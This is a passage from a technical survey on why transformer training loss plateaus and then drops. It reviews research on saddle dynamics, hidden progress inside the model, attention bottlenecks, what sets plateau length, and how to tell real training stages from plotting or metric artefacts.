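Rawal and DeWeese prove that fully connected networks with smooth nonlinear functions follow the same pattern when the initial layers have small weights and the rest have ordinary-sized weights. The escape time depends on the number of small layers and is inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets, which corresponds to "strength" in the toy model. Total depth affects only a constant factor. In simulations with one to six small layers, they set one constant from a single initial scale and then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales. The simulations used gradient flow, so they test the proof's approximations but not its assumption of infinitely small steps.

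One of their results limits how far the toy model generalises. If the targets depend on several features but the network has only one output, the features grow together as the network leaves the starting saddle, rather than one at a time, in proportions that the data and targets fix in advance. The toy model's loss drops in separate steps because each target has its own output and its own weights. The proof covers only the first escape, so it leaves open whether the features separate later.

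Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the direction in which a network leaves its starting point. Their networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Along the best escape direction, a single component dominates the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, the largest singular value is at least twice as large as any other. The network therefore moves towards a nearly rank-1 solution, as a saddle-to-saddle account would predict. They suggest that training then continues from saddle to saddle, but their theorems cover only the departure from the starting point.

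Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) make the broadest claim in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. Their framework covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They call a solution simple if a network can express it with few units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. This definition fits the attention heads in Yüksel and colleagues' work well, because three heads doing the same job amount to one. It less clearly matches the idea that a simpler solution predicts from fewer tokens, because a single head can cover a long stretch of text.

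### Three assumptions that real training breaks

Much of this theory assumes very small initial weights, which real transformers don't have. In the toy model, the plateau disappears if the weights start at about 0.3. But weights of ordinary size can still overlap very little with the solution. Zhou and colleagues start their wide two-layer networks from ordinary random weights, so the similarity between any student neuron and any teacher neuron is about 1/√d for d inputs, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. The loss still falls in stages. The network learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target first, and its neurons specialise later. Small overlap can therefore cause a delay even when the weights aren't small, though the formulas for the waiting time would need to change.

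Gradient flow leaves out the finite step size and the random batch noise of real training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that finite, noisy steps can erase features of the initial weights that gradient flow would preserve. This matters because the predicted delays depend on the initial weights, often only through the logarithm of their size.

Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily lead to a small step. In the toy model, which has no noise, Adam would leave the saddle quickly, but Varre and colleagues saw long plateaus with Adam. Batch noise is a likely reason, since the typical gradient size then reflects the noise, so the weak useful signal stays small after the division.

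The proofs also simplify attention. Varre and colleagues fix the second layer's value matrix, Wang and colleagues train one layer at a time, and Yüksel and colleagues let attention depend only on position. There is some evidence that such changes have little effect on the stages in small tasks. When Yüksel and colleagues removed layer normalisation and residual connections (the paths that carry a layer's input past it unchanged) from their transformers and merged the query and key matrices into one, the stages remained much the same. But the useful positions in their task are fixed. In natural text they change from one sentence to the next, so attention has to depend on the content of the tokens, which the position-only proof doesn't cover.

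## What changes inside the model while the loss is flat?

A model can keep changing while its loss is flat. In the four-weight model of the previous section, with the smallest starting weights, the product that fits the weak target grows about 400-fold during the plateau, while the loss barely changes. Researchers use the term "hidden progress" for changes that they can measure inside the model but can't see in the loss. Some of the best evidence for it in transformers comes from Gopalani and Hu, who tracked a small model through its plateau, then altered its attention to find out what was delaying the drop in loss.

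### Repeated outputs and parallel hidden states

The main task was the moving-window sum from the first section, in which the model copies the first number and then adds each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For the inputs 5, 9, 14 and 3, the outputs are 5, 14, 6 and 0. Each output after the first depends on exactly two input positions, and a correct attention map puts its weight on those two.

Gopalani and Hu's one-layer model used linear attention, which uses the match between a query and a key directly as the attention weight. Standard attention first passes the matches through softmax. Earlier work had attributed abrupt learning to softmax because it can make gradients vanish, so Gopalani and Hu left it out. The loss still plateaued, though the plateau was longer in a separate run with softmax.

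During the plateau, when only the first output was reliably right, the model filled most of the remaining positions with repetitions of a single number. For the example above, such an answer would be 5, 8, 8, 8. Gopalani and Hu measured this with the repetition frequency, the share of neighbouring pairs of outputs that are equal, which is 2/3 for that answer. It rose to about 0.8 in the model's answers in the first 50 steps, compared with about 0.06 in correct answers.

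The hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes its outputs, also became alike. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.95 across output positions, excluding the first. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. It was absent at the start of training and arose in the attention layer, where the vectors entering stayed distinct but those leaving became nearly parallel. One would expect this if the head has not yet learned which positions matter and so adds much the same mixture at every position.

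The collapse is probably better evidence than the repetition. The model outputs its most probable token at each position. A model that doesn't use the inputs gives all 17 numbers nearly equal probability, so a very slightly higher probability for one number is enough to make the model repeat it.

A third measure, attention progress, is the share of attention that falls on the correct positions:

attention progress = (sum of |weights| at correct positions) / (sum of |weights| at all positions)

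The absolute values are necessary because linear attention allows negative weights. Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, much more gradually than the loss fell. It had already increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved and repetition and similarity declined. But computing attention progress requires knowing the correct attention map, so it would be of little use for predicting a loss drop on a task that nobody has solved.

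### Changing the attention map

Many quantities inside a model change steadily during training, so it isn't hard to find one that rises before the loss drops. To test whether attention was delaying the drop, Gopalani and Hu changed the attention map and observed the effect on the plateau.

One set of runs multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant. Another used frozen components from a fully trained model and trained the other components from random initial weights.

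| Change | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Correct attention weights × 10 | Faster convergence; similarity peaked at about 0.6 |
| Correct attention weights × 0.5 or × 0.2 | Longer plateau, with prolonged repetition and collapse |
| Final query and key weights | No clear plateau; similarity reached about 0.45 |
| All final attention weights | Slightly faster still; similarity reached about 0.15 |
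| Final feed-forward block (MLP) | Plateau, repetition and collapse remained |
| Final embeddings and output layer | Plateau, repetition and collapse remained |

These results are stronger evidence than the timing because the researchers chose when and how to change the attention. Strengthening the correct weights shortened the plateau, and weakening them lengthened it. When the strengthening began at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity fell immediately. The results with the frozen MLP and embeddings also rule out the simpler explanation that any trained component would have helped by leaving less to learn.

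Linear attention weights don't have to add up to 1, so multiplying the correct ones by 10 also increases their contribution to the gradient. This may be part of why the model learned faster. The runs with final attention weights avoid this problem. They also used the final embeddings, since the attention map depends on them, but the last row of the table shows that embeddings alone were not enough.

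Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, repeated the intervention on a different task with softmax attention. Their one-layer model read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more. Each output bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. The loss had long plateaus separated by drops, and they matched a drop to the model learning the rule for one output bit. When they added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

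### Why better attention barely lowers the loss

In the moving-window sum, attending to only one of the two correct numbers barely lowers the loss. The inputs run from 1 to 16, and a model that ignores them can't get below 2.833 nats on a sum. Attending to one correct number lowers that minimum by just 0.06 nats, to 2.773, because the model can infer only that the sum isn't that same number. A model that attends to both numbers can reach zero loss.

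Sparse parity is a more extreme case. The input is a row of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. As with the target x₁x₂x₃ in the previous section, no relevant bit is useful without all the others. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which predates most of the work on transformer plateaus, examined how networks learn this task. The networks' error typically stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly, which looks like the result of a random search that eventually found the right bits.

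Several observations are evidence against random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, but none of the million runs by Barak and colleagues succeeded near the start of training. Runs from the same initial weights took similar times to succeed even when they were trained on different data. If each neuron were searching independently, wider networks would find the answer proportionally faster, but the benefit of extra width levelled off.

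The gradient contains information about the right bits from the beginning. Barak and colleagues demonstrate this with a single neuron that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose there are five bits, the label is the product of the first two, and all five weights start at 1. With a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the first step along the average gradient raises each of the two relevant weights by 0.19 times the learning rate and lowers each of the other three by 0.06 times that rate. This step separates the relevant bits from the rest, even though a single neuron of this kind can't compute their product.

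This difference, called a Fourier gap, shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) for this neuron. Detecting it therefore takes roughly n^(k−1) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 2,500 for k = 3 relevant bits out of n = 50. In trained networks, the largest change in any weight since the start grew during the plateau, and this growth distinguished real learning from training on random labels. For an idealised network with k of at least 3 and large n, gradient flow provably spends nearly all the time before success with an error of at least 49%.

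Most of this evidence comes from networks without attention. Barak and colleagues trained small transformers on parity, but these succeeded less reliably and needed batches of at least 16. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites further proofs of hidden progress for networks that learn to imitate other networks.

### What the model can compute before the drop

Weight movement and attention progress measure how far a model has come, but not whether it can already compute part of the answer. To test this, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. They then used probes to try to read the intermediate results of standard algorithms, such as the carry bit in binary addition, from the models' activations. Before the loss dropped, probes could recover carries at the early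 positions better than probes on a randomly initialised model could.

They call these "quiet features" and argue that the features help cause the drop. To test this, they removed the carry from a model that had learned 16-bit addition. The loss rose from less than a billionth of a nat to 0.031, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This shows that the finished model uses the carry, but not that computing the carry during the plateau helped cause the drop. The effect is also small, since a loss of 0.031 still corresponds to a probability of about 97% for the correct token. Many quiet features became harder to recover after the drop, so the finished models may have replaced some of them.

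An earlier study, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), shows that one part of a model can progress during a plateau while another does not. It describes a four-layer BERT trained to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices. About 30% of the entries were missing, and a model could infer them because every row of a matrix was a combination of the same two rows. The loss was the mean squared error.

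Until about step 15,000, the model copied the visible matrix entries and output roughly 0 for the missing ones. Its squared error on missing entries was 0.2236, close to the 2/9 (about 0.222) expected from always guessing 0. When the researchers replaced the symbol for a missing entry with the number 0.44, the model output about 0.44 there, so it was copying. After the loss dropped, the model computed the missing entries with an error of about 0.013. Some heads then attended to the row of the entry in question and others to its column.

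Forcing every head to spread its attention evenly did not change the error on missing entries before the drop, but afterwards it raised the error to 0.218, close to its plateau level. The number embeddings had nearly reached their final arrangement before the drop. Copying requires the model to recognise numbers, which would explain why it learned these embeddings early. The position embeddings clustered by column only after the drop.

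Gopalani and colleagues also put the final query, key and value weights into the model at step 4,000, but this did not help with the missing entries at all. So good attention removes a plateau only if the later layers can use its output or have the chance to learn how. In the moving-window runs, the later layers kept training after the researchers supplied the attention weights.

### The same mechanism in language models, or only the same symptom?

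Gopalani and Hu found repetition and collapse in language models too. They gave early Pythia checkpoints 100 school-level science questions and compared the hidden states across eight generated tokens. In models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 at initialisation and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were just one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and fell to about 0.43 by step 600.

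The collapse in language models could easily have a different cause. Language models pass through a phase in which their predictions resemble token frequencies. A model that predicts the same frequencies at every position needs nearly the same hidden state at every position, and its most probable token will always be the same. For Pythia, Belrose and colleagues found the closest match to token frequencies between steps 64 and 256, which is also when one would expect strong collapse. Gopalani and Hu did not change the attention in these models, and ordinary pretraining has no clear plateau at that point for attention to prolong. In both cases, though, the model has yet to learn how to use most of its context.

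There is better evidence for an attention bottleneck in language models, but it concerns abilities that appear later in training. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters on single prompts, such as a repeated sequence of digits for the model to continue. The probability of the correct token stayed low for much of training, then jumped between two checkpoints. When they inserted the attention maps of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, without changing its weights, they recovered most of the improvement. For the repeated sequence, the maps included the previous-token and copying patterns of an induction circuit.

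The older checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once something directed its attention to it, unlike the matrix-completion model at step 4,000. But Baherwani and colleagues selected the 16 heads by how much each one helped on the same prompt, which favours a large effect. The inserted maps also came from a model that had processed the prompt with its own later weights, so they may reflect more than what the attention heads had learned. The researchers tested only a few simple abilities and leave open whether larger models acquire harder ones in the same way.

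### Why is the correct attention map slow to form?

Gopalani and Hu showed that slow learning of attention patterns prolongs the plateau, but they did not explain why this learning is slow or how its speed depends on the complexity of the task. Later theoretical work partly answers these questions.

One is that attention has to wait for the output layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied a one-layer transformer that has to decide whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. Its output is a weighted sum, Σ βᵢγᵢ − 1, where γᵢ is the share of attention on symbol i and βᵢ is that symbol's output weight. Raising the attention score of symbol i changes the output at the rate

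γᵢ · (βᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ)

The bracket compares the symbol's output weight with the average under the current attention. If all output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol, so the attention scores have no gradient. The scores can begin to favor the symbol that matters only after the output weights have begun to distinguish it. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the model solves the task when training takes one step on the output weights, then one on attention, and then continues on the output weights. If training instead starts from even attention, takes a single attention step first, and then updates only the output weights, the model fails for at least one choice of symbol.

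Giving the moving-window model its final MLP did not shorten the plateau much, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In the matrix-completion study, the loss also plateaued before it dropped, even when all components except the attention layers were frozen at their final values. Some of the delay therefore probably arises within the attention layers.

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses transformers with small initial weights and finds that the query and key matrices stay small while the value and feed-forward matrices grow. This may be because the query and key weights multiply each other and both start small, which also delayed the induction head in Wang and colleagues' model.

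Slow attention learning doesn't always keep the loss high, however. In the simplified setting of *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026), when the query and key weights learned 100 times more slowly than the output and value weights, the loss fell to zero while attention was still nearly uniform. Plateau length also varies among tasks that do need sharp attention. Copying a sequence requires a correct attention map, as the moving-window sum does, but Gopalani and Hu saw only a very brief plateau in copying. Each correct position is useful by itself in copying, whereas a single correct position in the moving-window sum is worth only 0.06 nats. This could explain much of the difference in plateau length, but nobody has yet derived the length from it.

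## What decides how long a plateau lasts?

A plateau's height depends on what the simpler predictor misses, and its length depends on how much training it takes to learn the missing part. The two often rise together when a task gets harder, so they are easy to confuse. Sahasrabudhe (2026) separated them with a lookup task in *Marginals Before Conditionals*.

### Height and length in a lookup task

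Each six-character string in the task has K possible four-character answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is right. A model can reach zero loss by using the selector. Without it, the best the model can do is give each answer a probability of 1/K, for a loss of ln K, or 3.00 nats when K = 20.

Sahasrabudhe trained a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 parameters. For every K from 3 to 36, the loss fell to ln K within a few hundred steps and then plateaued. The plateau's height was 1.01 ± 0.02 times ln K.

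The number of string-selector combinations, D, is the number of strings times K, so raising K alone also enlarges the dataset. Sahasrabudhe therefore held D at 10,000 and reduced the number of strings as K rose. The waiting time, counted until the loss fell below half of ln K, was about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With D at 20,000 it was about 3,950 steps, again for every K. Over ten dataset sizes from 3,000 to 36,000, the waiting time grew as

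waiting time ∝ D^1.19

Doubling the dataset thus makes the plateau about 2.3 times as long. Most of the increase arises because the model sees each combination less often when the dataset is larger. With 128 examples per step, the model had seen each combination about 19 times when the loss dropped at D = 3,000, and about 31 times at D = 36,000. Sahasrabudhe does not explain this rise in repetitions.

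The claim that the wait depends on D and not on K is much better supported than any particular waiting time or exponent. For K = 20 and D = 20,000, the paper gives a waiting time of 3,950 steps in the dataset-size comparison, 3,200 in the batch-size comparison, and about 8,700 in the account of the model's internals. The last figure is close to the 8,750 steps reported for K = 36, so it may be a labelling mistake. The exponent also varies. A separate comparison of architectures gives 1.70 for transformers, which would multiply the wait by 3.2 each time D doubles. Most results come from one seed, and where Sahasrabudhe ran three, the standard deviation was between 22% and 71% of the mean.

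### Does the selector matter before the loss drops?

To find out when the model started using the selector, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch and measured how much the loss rose. Early in the plateau, it didn't rise. On average, the rise first exceeded 0.1 nats about halfway through the waiting time.

Part of this lead comes from the thresholds, since a change of 0.1 nats counts as use of the selector but the loss has to fall by 1.5 nats (for K = 20) to count as a drop. The size of the lead also depends on which of the three conflicting waiting times is right. For K = 20, the shuffling effect appeared around step 2,750, with 14%, 30% or 68% of the wait remaining.

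Sahasrabudhe attributes the change to one first-layer attention head that routes the selector's information. At K = 20, removing it midway through the drop raised the loss by 1.72 nats, compared with 1.07 for the next most important head. At K = 10 the gap was much smaller, 1.41 compared with 1.30, and the other two first-layer heads were close behind. Before the drop, removing any single head raised the loss by less than 0.03 nats. The shuffling test is decent evidence that the model starts to use the selector early, but the removals don't show that one particular head is responsible.

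### Does gradient noise prolong the plateau?

Sahasrabudhe argues that noise in the gradients estimated from each batch keeps the model near the solution that ignores the selector. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which amplifies the effect of this noise, lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. More noise should have helped a model trapped behind a barrier escape sooner. Measurements of the loss surface also point to a saddle, where the curvature in the downward direction is about 1/560 of the steepest curvature.

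This is good evidence against a barrier, but a higher learning rate makes every step larger as well as changing the noise. Steps that are too large overshoot back and forth along the steep directions, even without noise. The runs with three seeds look more like this instability. At D = 20,000, raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.003 lengthened the average wait from 5,750 to 30,300 steps, and at 0.005 at least one run failed to escape within 50,000 steps. The wait did not always increase with the rate. At D = 5,000, it averaged 2,850 steps at a rate of 0.005, 3,250 at 0.007 and 2,183 at 0.01.

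Changing the batch size is a cleaner test, because the learning rate stays fixed:

| Examples per step | Waiting time (steps) | Examples seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Sahasrabudhe measures the plateau in training examples and finds a 1.8-fold delay at the smallest batch size. This comes from one run, and there is no clear trend at batch sizes of 64 and above, so it could be luck. But counting examples may also hide an effect of gradient noise. At a fixed learning rate, training without noise would take about the same number of steps at any batch size, and here the number differs 23-fold, so noise probably slows this model down. Some of the slowing may come from the Adam-type optimiser, which takes smaller useful steps when gradients are noisy. That would account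 for a factor of about four at most, because noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Sahasrabudhe proposes testing the effect of noise more directly by adding random noise to the gradient and changing nothing else.

### How often each fact appears

The lookup task resembles learning facts about people, where the name and the question together determine the answer. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), giving each person six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. The test biographies used sentence templates that the model had not seen with that person, so it couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

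If a model knows which values each attribute can take but nothing about individuals, its average loss on an attribute is the logarithm of the number of possible values. With 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and about 74,000 birth dates, this averages about 6.8 nats per attribute. The loss quickly fell to this baseline and plateaued there. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people, much as the wait in the lookup task grew with D.

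Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, that the model must be trained on several examples about the same person before it can learn that the attributes belong to that person. The plateau also disappeared when they supplied attention patterns from a model that had already passed it, so the delay seems to come from learning to attend to the name.

If the delay comes from learning attention, making a few people appear more often should shorten it, because attention learned on them also works for everyone else. The researchers made the probability of the i-th person proportional to i^(−α). The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common 1% would account for about 23% of the biographies. More uneven distributions lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted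 to the common people.

After the plateau, uneven data becomes a disadvantage because the people who appear least often lower the average performance. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally did better than either fixed distribution, especially when there were many people to learn. Zucchet and colleagues ran five seeds for the basic result but only one for these comparisons, and they call the schedule preliminary.

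### Formulas for learning where to look

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) derived the length of a plateau from the structure of a task. Their model reads T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and must output a fixed linear transformation of one token. It has to learn both the transformation and which token to use. Attention is spread evenly at first, so the right token supplies only 1/T of the signal.

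Two numbers describe the early training. One, w, is how far the output weights have moved towards the right transformation. The other, Δ, is how much higher the right token's attention score is than the others'. Both start at zero. If the right token appears B times in the sequence, then early in training

dw/dt ≈ e^Δ · B/(√d · T)

dΔ/dt ≈ w · e^Δ · B/(√d · T)

The attention score can't grow until w does, and each then speeds up the other. Zucchet and colleagues approximate these equations near the starting point and obtain the time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε:

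t ≈ (√d · T / 2B) · ln(2ε · √d · T / B)

The approximation treats e^Δ as roughly 1 + Δ. Keeping the exponential gives Δ = w²/2 and a total wait of about 1.25 · √d · T / B, with no logarithm. For 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, with B = 1 and ε = 0.8, the published formula gives about 18,000 time units and the exponential version gives about 5,100. The power law the researchers fitted to their simulations, 1.51 · d^0.49 · (T/B)^0.99, gives about 5,600. The scaling with √d · T is therefore sound, but the logarithm probably comes from the approximation.

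The size of the initial weights doesn't affect the plateau's length here, because evenly spread attention passes on some signal from the start. Initial size matters much more near a saddle where several small weights are multiplied together, as *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also derives.

The exponents changed when the researchers trained real transformers with Adam. They also tested associative recall, in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs and must give the value for one key, as an induction head would. Their fitted power laws imply these effects on the wait:

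| Model and task | Doubling the sequence length or number of pairs | Doubling the dimension or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | × 2.0 | × 1.4 |
| Two-layer transformer, same kind of task | × 1.7 | × 2.4 |
| Transformer, associative recall | × 4.8 | × 1.7 |

Zucchet and colleagues suspect that recall is so sensitive to the number of pairs because two attention layers must learn at once and each adds to the exponent, but they have not tested this. The optimiser also mattered. Plain gradient descent took up to nearly 100 times as many steps as Adam on the hardest versions of the first task.

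Longer sequences don't always lengthen a plateau. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed in fewer steps when contexts were longer. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to learn the update rules of cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to fixed local rules). In some settings, as sequences grew, the plateau first became shorter because the model had more useful information, then longer because it had more positions to search.

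### Repetition and variety can both shorten the wait

In associative recall, repeating the relevant pair within a sequence sped up learning by a factor of up to four. Making some keys more common across the dataset sped it up by a factor of up to two. Zucchet and colleagues measured both on test data without repetition. For the second kind, their simplified model predicts a wait proportional to

√d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

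where p is the probability that the relevant token is one particular repeated token. With d = 64, a p of 0.5 would cut the wait to about a quarter. Too much repetition taught the transformers a shortcut, however. If the right pair often appears twice, choosing the most frequent value works well in training and fails on a test without repeats.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found that training on more varied tasks can also shorten a plateau. Each of their sequences contains inputs paired with the outputs of a hidden function, and the model must work out the function from the earlier pairs. During the plateau, the model's predictions depended on the kind of function but not on the examples that would have identified the particular one. On parities of two bits, for instance, its accuracy was about 55%, the best possible without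 the examples.

They then trained transformers on up to six kinds of function at once, and averaged the number of steps to the end of the plateau over three seeds:

| Task | Steps when trained alone | Steps when trained with the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 1,900 |
| Linear regression, three relevant inputs | 33,800 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 2,400 |
| Leaky ReLU regression | 9,700 | 1,900 |
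| Parity of two bits | over 1,000,000 | 2,300 |
| Parity of three bits | over 1,000,000 | 3,200 |

The batch size was the same throughout, so each task in the mixture supplied only a sixth of the examples. The model trained on the mixture still left the linear regression plateau after seeing about 1/110 as many linear regression examples as the model trained on that task alone.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some structure that is slow to learn, and that training on several tasks together makes it easier to find. This is supported by a model that had just left the plateau on one task and then learned another with a shorter plateau. They could not identify the shared structure, but it is apparently not an induction head, because pretraining on a retrieval task that an induction head solves gave little benefit. Training on several tasks together did not shorten every task's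 plateau. Adding sequences generated by random automata shortened the other tasks' plateaus, but the automata task's own plateau stayed as long as before.

Repetition and variety can both shorten a plateau because they change different things about the data. Using fewer people or keys leaves the model fewer separate associations to memorise before the shared attention pattern becomes useful, while adding more kinds of function gives a shared computation more sources of training signal. If this explanation is right, a plateau should shorten whenever a larger part of each batch trains what the examples have in common, but nobody has tested the two effects in the same experiment.

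### Changing the softmax

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, tried to shorten plateaus by changing the attention mechanism. In their main task, a vision transformer receives two digits and two pictures of clothing. It must classify the top-right picture if the digits match and the bottom-left picture if they don't. The transformers soon learned to classify clothing but chose between the pictures at random, often for hundreds of passes through the data. With some random seeds, they still had not learned to compare the digits after 1,000 passes. A convolutional network of similar size learned both steps immediately.

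The researchers traced the problem to softmax, which can make the gradients for some attention weights very small while others remain large. Raising the overall learning rate therefore doesn't help. Standard attention divides its scores by a fixed number, 8 in these models, before the softmax. If two scores differ by 2, the position with the higher score then gets only 1.28 times the weight of the other. A variant called NormSoftmax divides by the scores' standard deviation instead when that is smaller. If the standard deviation were 1, the higher-scoring position would get 7.4 times the weight.

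NormSoftmax was the most effective change. The researchers also tried starting with a small divisor and raising it to the usual value during training. These changes sped up learning and made more runs succeed. In masked language modelling on Wikipedia, the loss also dropped earlier. Softmax can't be the whole cause, since Gopalani and Hu saw a plateau without it.

### Telling a plateau from a stuck run

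Training has a finite budget, and Rawal and DeWeese point out that the final model will lack whatever has not emerged by the end. Someone watching a flat loss therefore has to decide whether to wait, and several checks that take little compute can help.

A sensible first step is to calculate the losses of simple baselines, such as token frequencies, bigrams, or an even guess among the remaining candidates. If the model's loss stays within a percent or so of one of them, the model probably hasn't learned whatever separates that baseline from the next. It also helps to check that a lower loss is possible. But matching a baseline is little help in predicting whether the loss will fall later. In Sahasrabudhe's task, a two-layer linear network reached a loss of ln K, as the transformer did, and was still there after 30,000 steps because it can't combine the string with the selector as the task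 requires.

The shuffling test gives more information. It compares the loss before and after swapping the tokens that should matter between examples, with everything else fixed. If shuffling starts to raise the loss while the ordinary loss is still flat, the model has started to use those tokens, and waiting is reasonable. If shuffling has no effect, the run may still be healthy, since the Sahasrabudhe runs showed no effect for roughly the first half of the plateau. The test requires a good guess about which tokens matter, and nobody has measured how often shuffling raises the loss in runs that never improve.

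Attention to the relevant positions can also rise before the loss falls. In the biography experiments, Zucchet and colleagues saw attention to the person's name drop at first, while the model learned which values were common, and then climb throughout the plateau. A steady rise over several checkpoints is therefore more useful than a single reading. Even so, a model may attend strongly to the right token without being able to use it.

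The most direct way to check whether a run was just unlucky is to repeat it with new seeds. Hoffmann and colleagues report both the share of seeds that escape and the average time those seeds take, because the average alone would hide the failures. A few seeds can show that escape is possible, but they are weak evidence that it isn't. If three runs all fail, the true chance of escape within that training budget could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. After ten failures, the upper limit is 26%. A learning rate that is too high can produce the same flat curve, so it is worth lowering the rate in some of these runs.

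When full runs take too much compute, researchers can time the drop on smaller versions of the task and extrapolate. A power law fitted to Sahasrabudhe's plateau lengths at D = 3,000 and D = 10,000 predicts about 8,300 steps at D = 36,000, and the run with the same seed took 8,750. Three seeds at that size averaged 10,867 steps, with a standard deviation of 3,349, so even a good extrapolation needs a wide margin of error. Extrapolation could also fail badly where plateau length doesn't change steadily with size. In the cellular-automata task of Baherwani and colleagues, models trained on the hardest settings stayed on the plateau for all 10,000 steps.

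## How are stage boundaries found, and do they hold up?

A drop in the loss marks an obvious boundary in a training run, but many of the changes described so far took place while the loss was flat or falling smoothly. To call such changes stages, researchers need another way to locate the boundaries between them. Anyone can draw a line somewhere in a training run, so a convincing boundary should meet four conditions:

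- A rule fixed in advance determines where it lies.
- Independent measures of the model change there too.
- It recurs when researchers repeat the run with new seeds.
- It survives a change of metric or time axis.

The in-context unigram plateau that Edelman and colleagues reported does well by these standards. Researchers can calculate its height before training, the model's predictions during the plateau match those of the unigram predictor, and the plateau appeared in all ten seeds.

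### Plateaus that come from the plot

Training curves often have a logarithmic time axis, which gives the steps from 10 to 100 as much room as those from 1,000 to 10,000. This can create a plateau by itself. Suppose the loss above its final value is exp(−t/1000), where t is the training step:

| Step | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

A loss that always falls at a rate proportional to what remains has no stages, and on an ordinary time axis it falls fastest at the very beginning. On a logarithmic time axis, the same curve looks flat, then steep, then flat again. The slope on a log axis equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the training time t, so any smooth curve looks flat near the start.

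Plotting loss on a linear step axis is therefore a useful check. On that axis, the curve must get steeper when a real plateau ends, which a sum of decaying exponentials never does. The check isn't perfect, because learning-rate warmup can cause the same steepening by slowing the start of training. If the rate rises linearly from zero over 1,000 steps, the first 100 steps contribute only 1% of the total learning rate over that period.

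The choice of metric can create a jump as well. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that reported "emergent abilities" of language models were artefacts of all-or-nothing metrics, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others, and that the answer counts only if all ten are right:

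| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

An evaluation that scores only whole answers shows almost no progress until the model is already good at each token. Schaeffer and colleagues were responding to claims that larger models had abilities that small models seemed to lack. In plots of performance against model scale, each point is a separate trained model, and the score is often exact-match accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to accuracy across the checkpoints of one run.

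Metric choice doesn't explain the plateaus in earlier sections. Cross-entropy has no threshold and falls with even a small increase in the correct token's probability, so the metric can't be why a model's loss stays at the unigram value and then falls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in internal representations, and concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all.

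Even a continuous metric can make steady learning look sudden. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 9 nats to 0, the token's probability stays below 0.05 for the first two-thirds of the time and then rises quickly to 1. The sudden rises in probability that Baherwani and colleagues saw in Pythia are therefore weaker evidence of a transition than a sudden drop in loss on the same tokens would be.

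### The local learning coefficient

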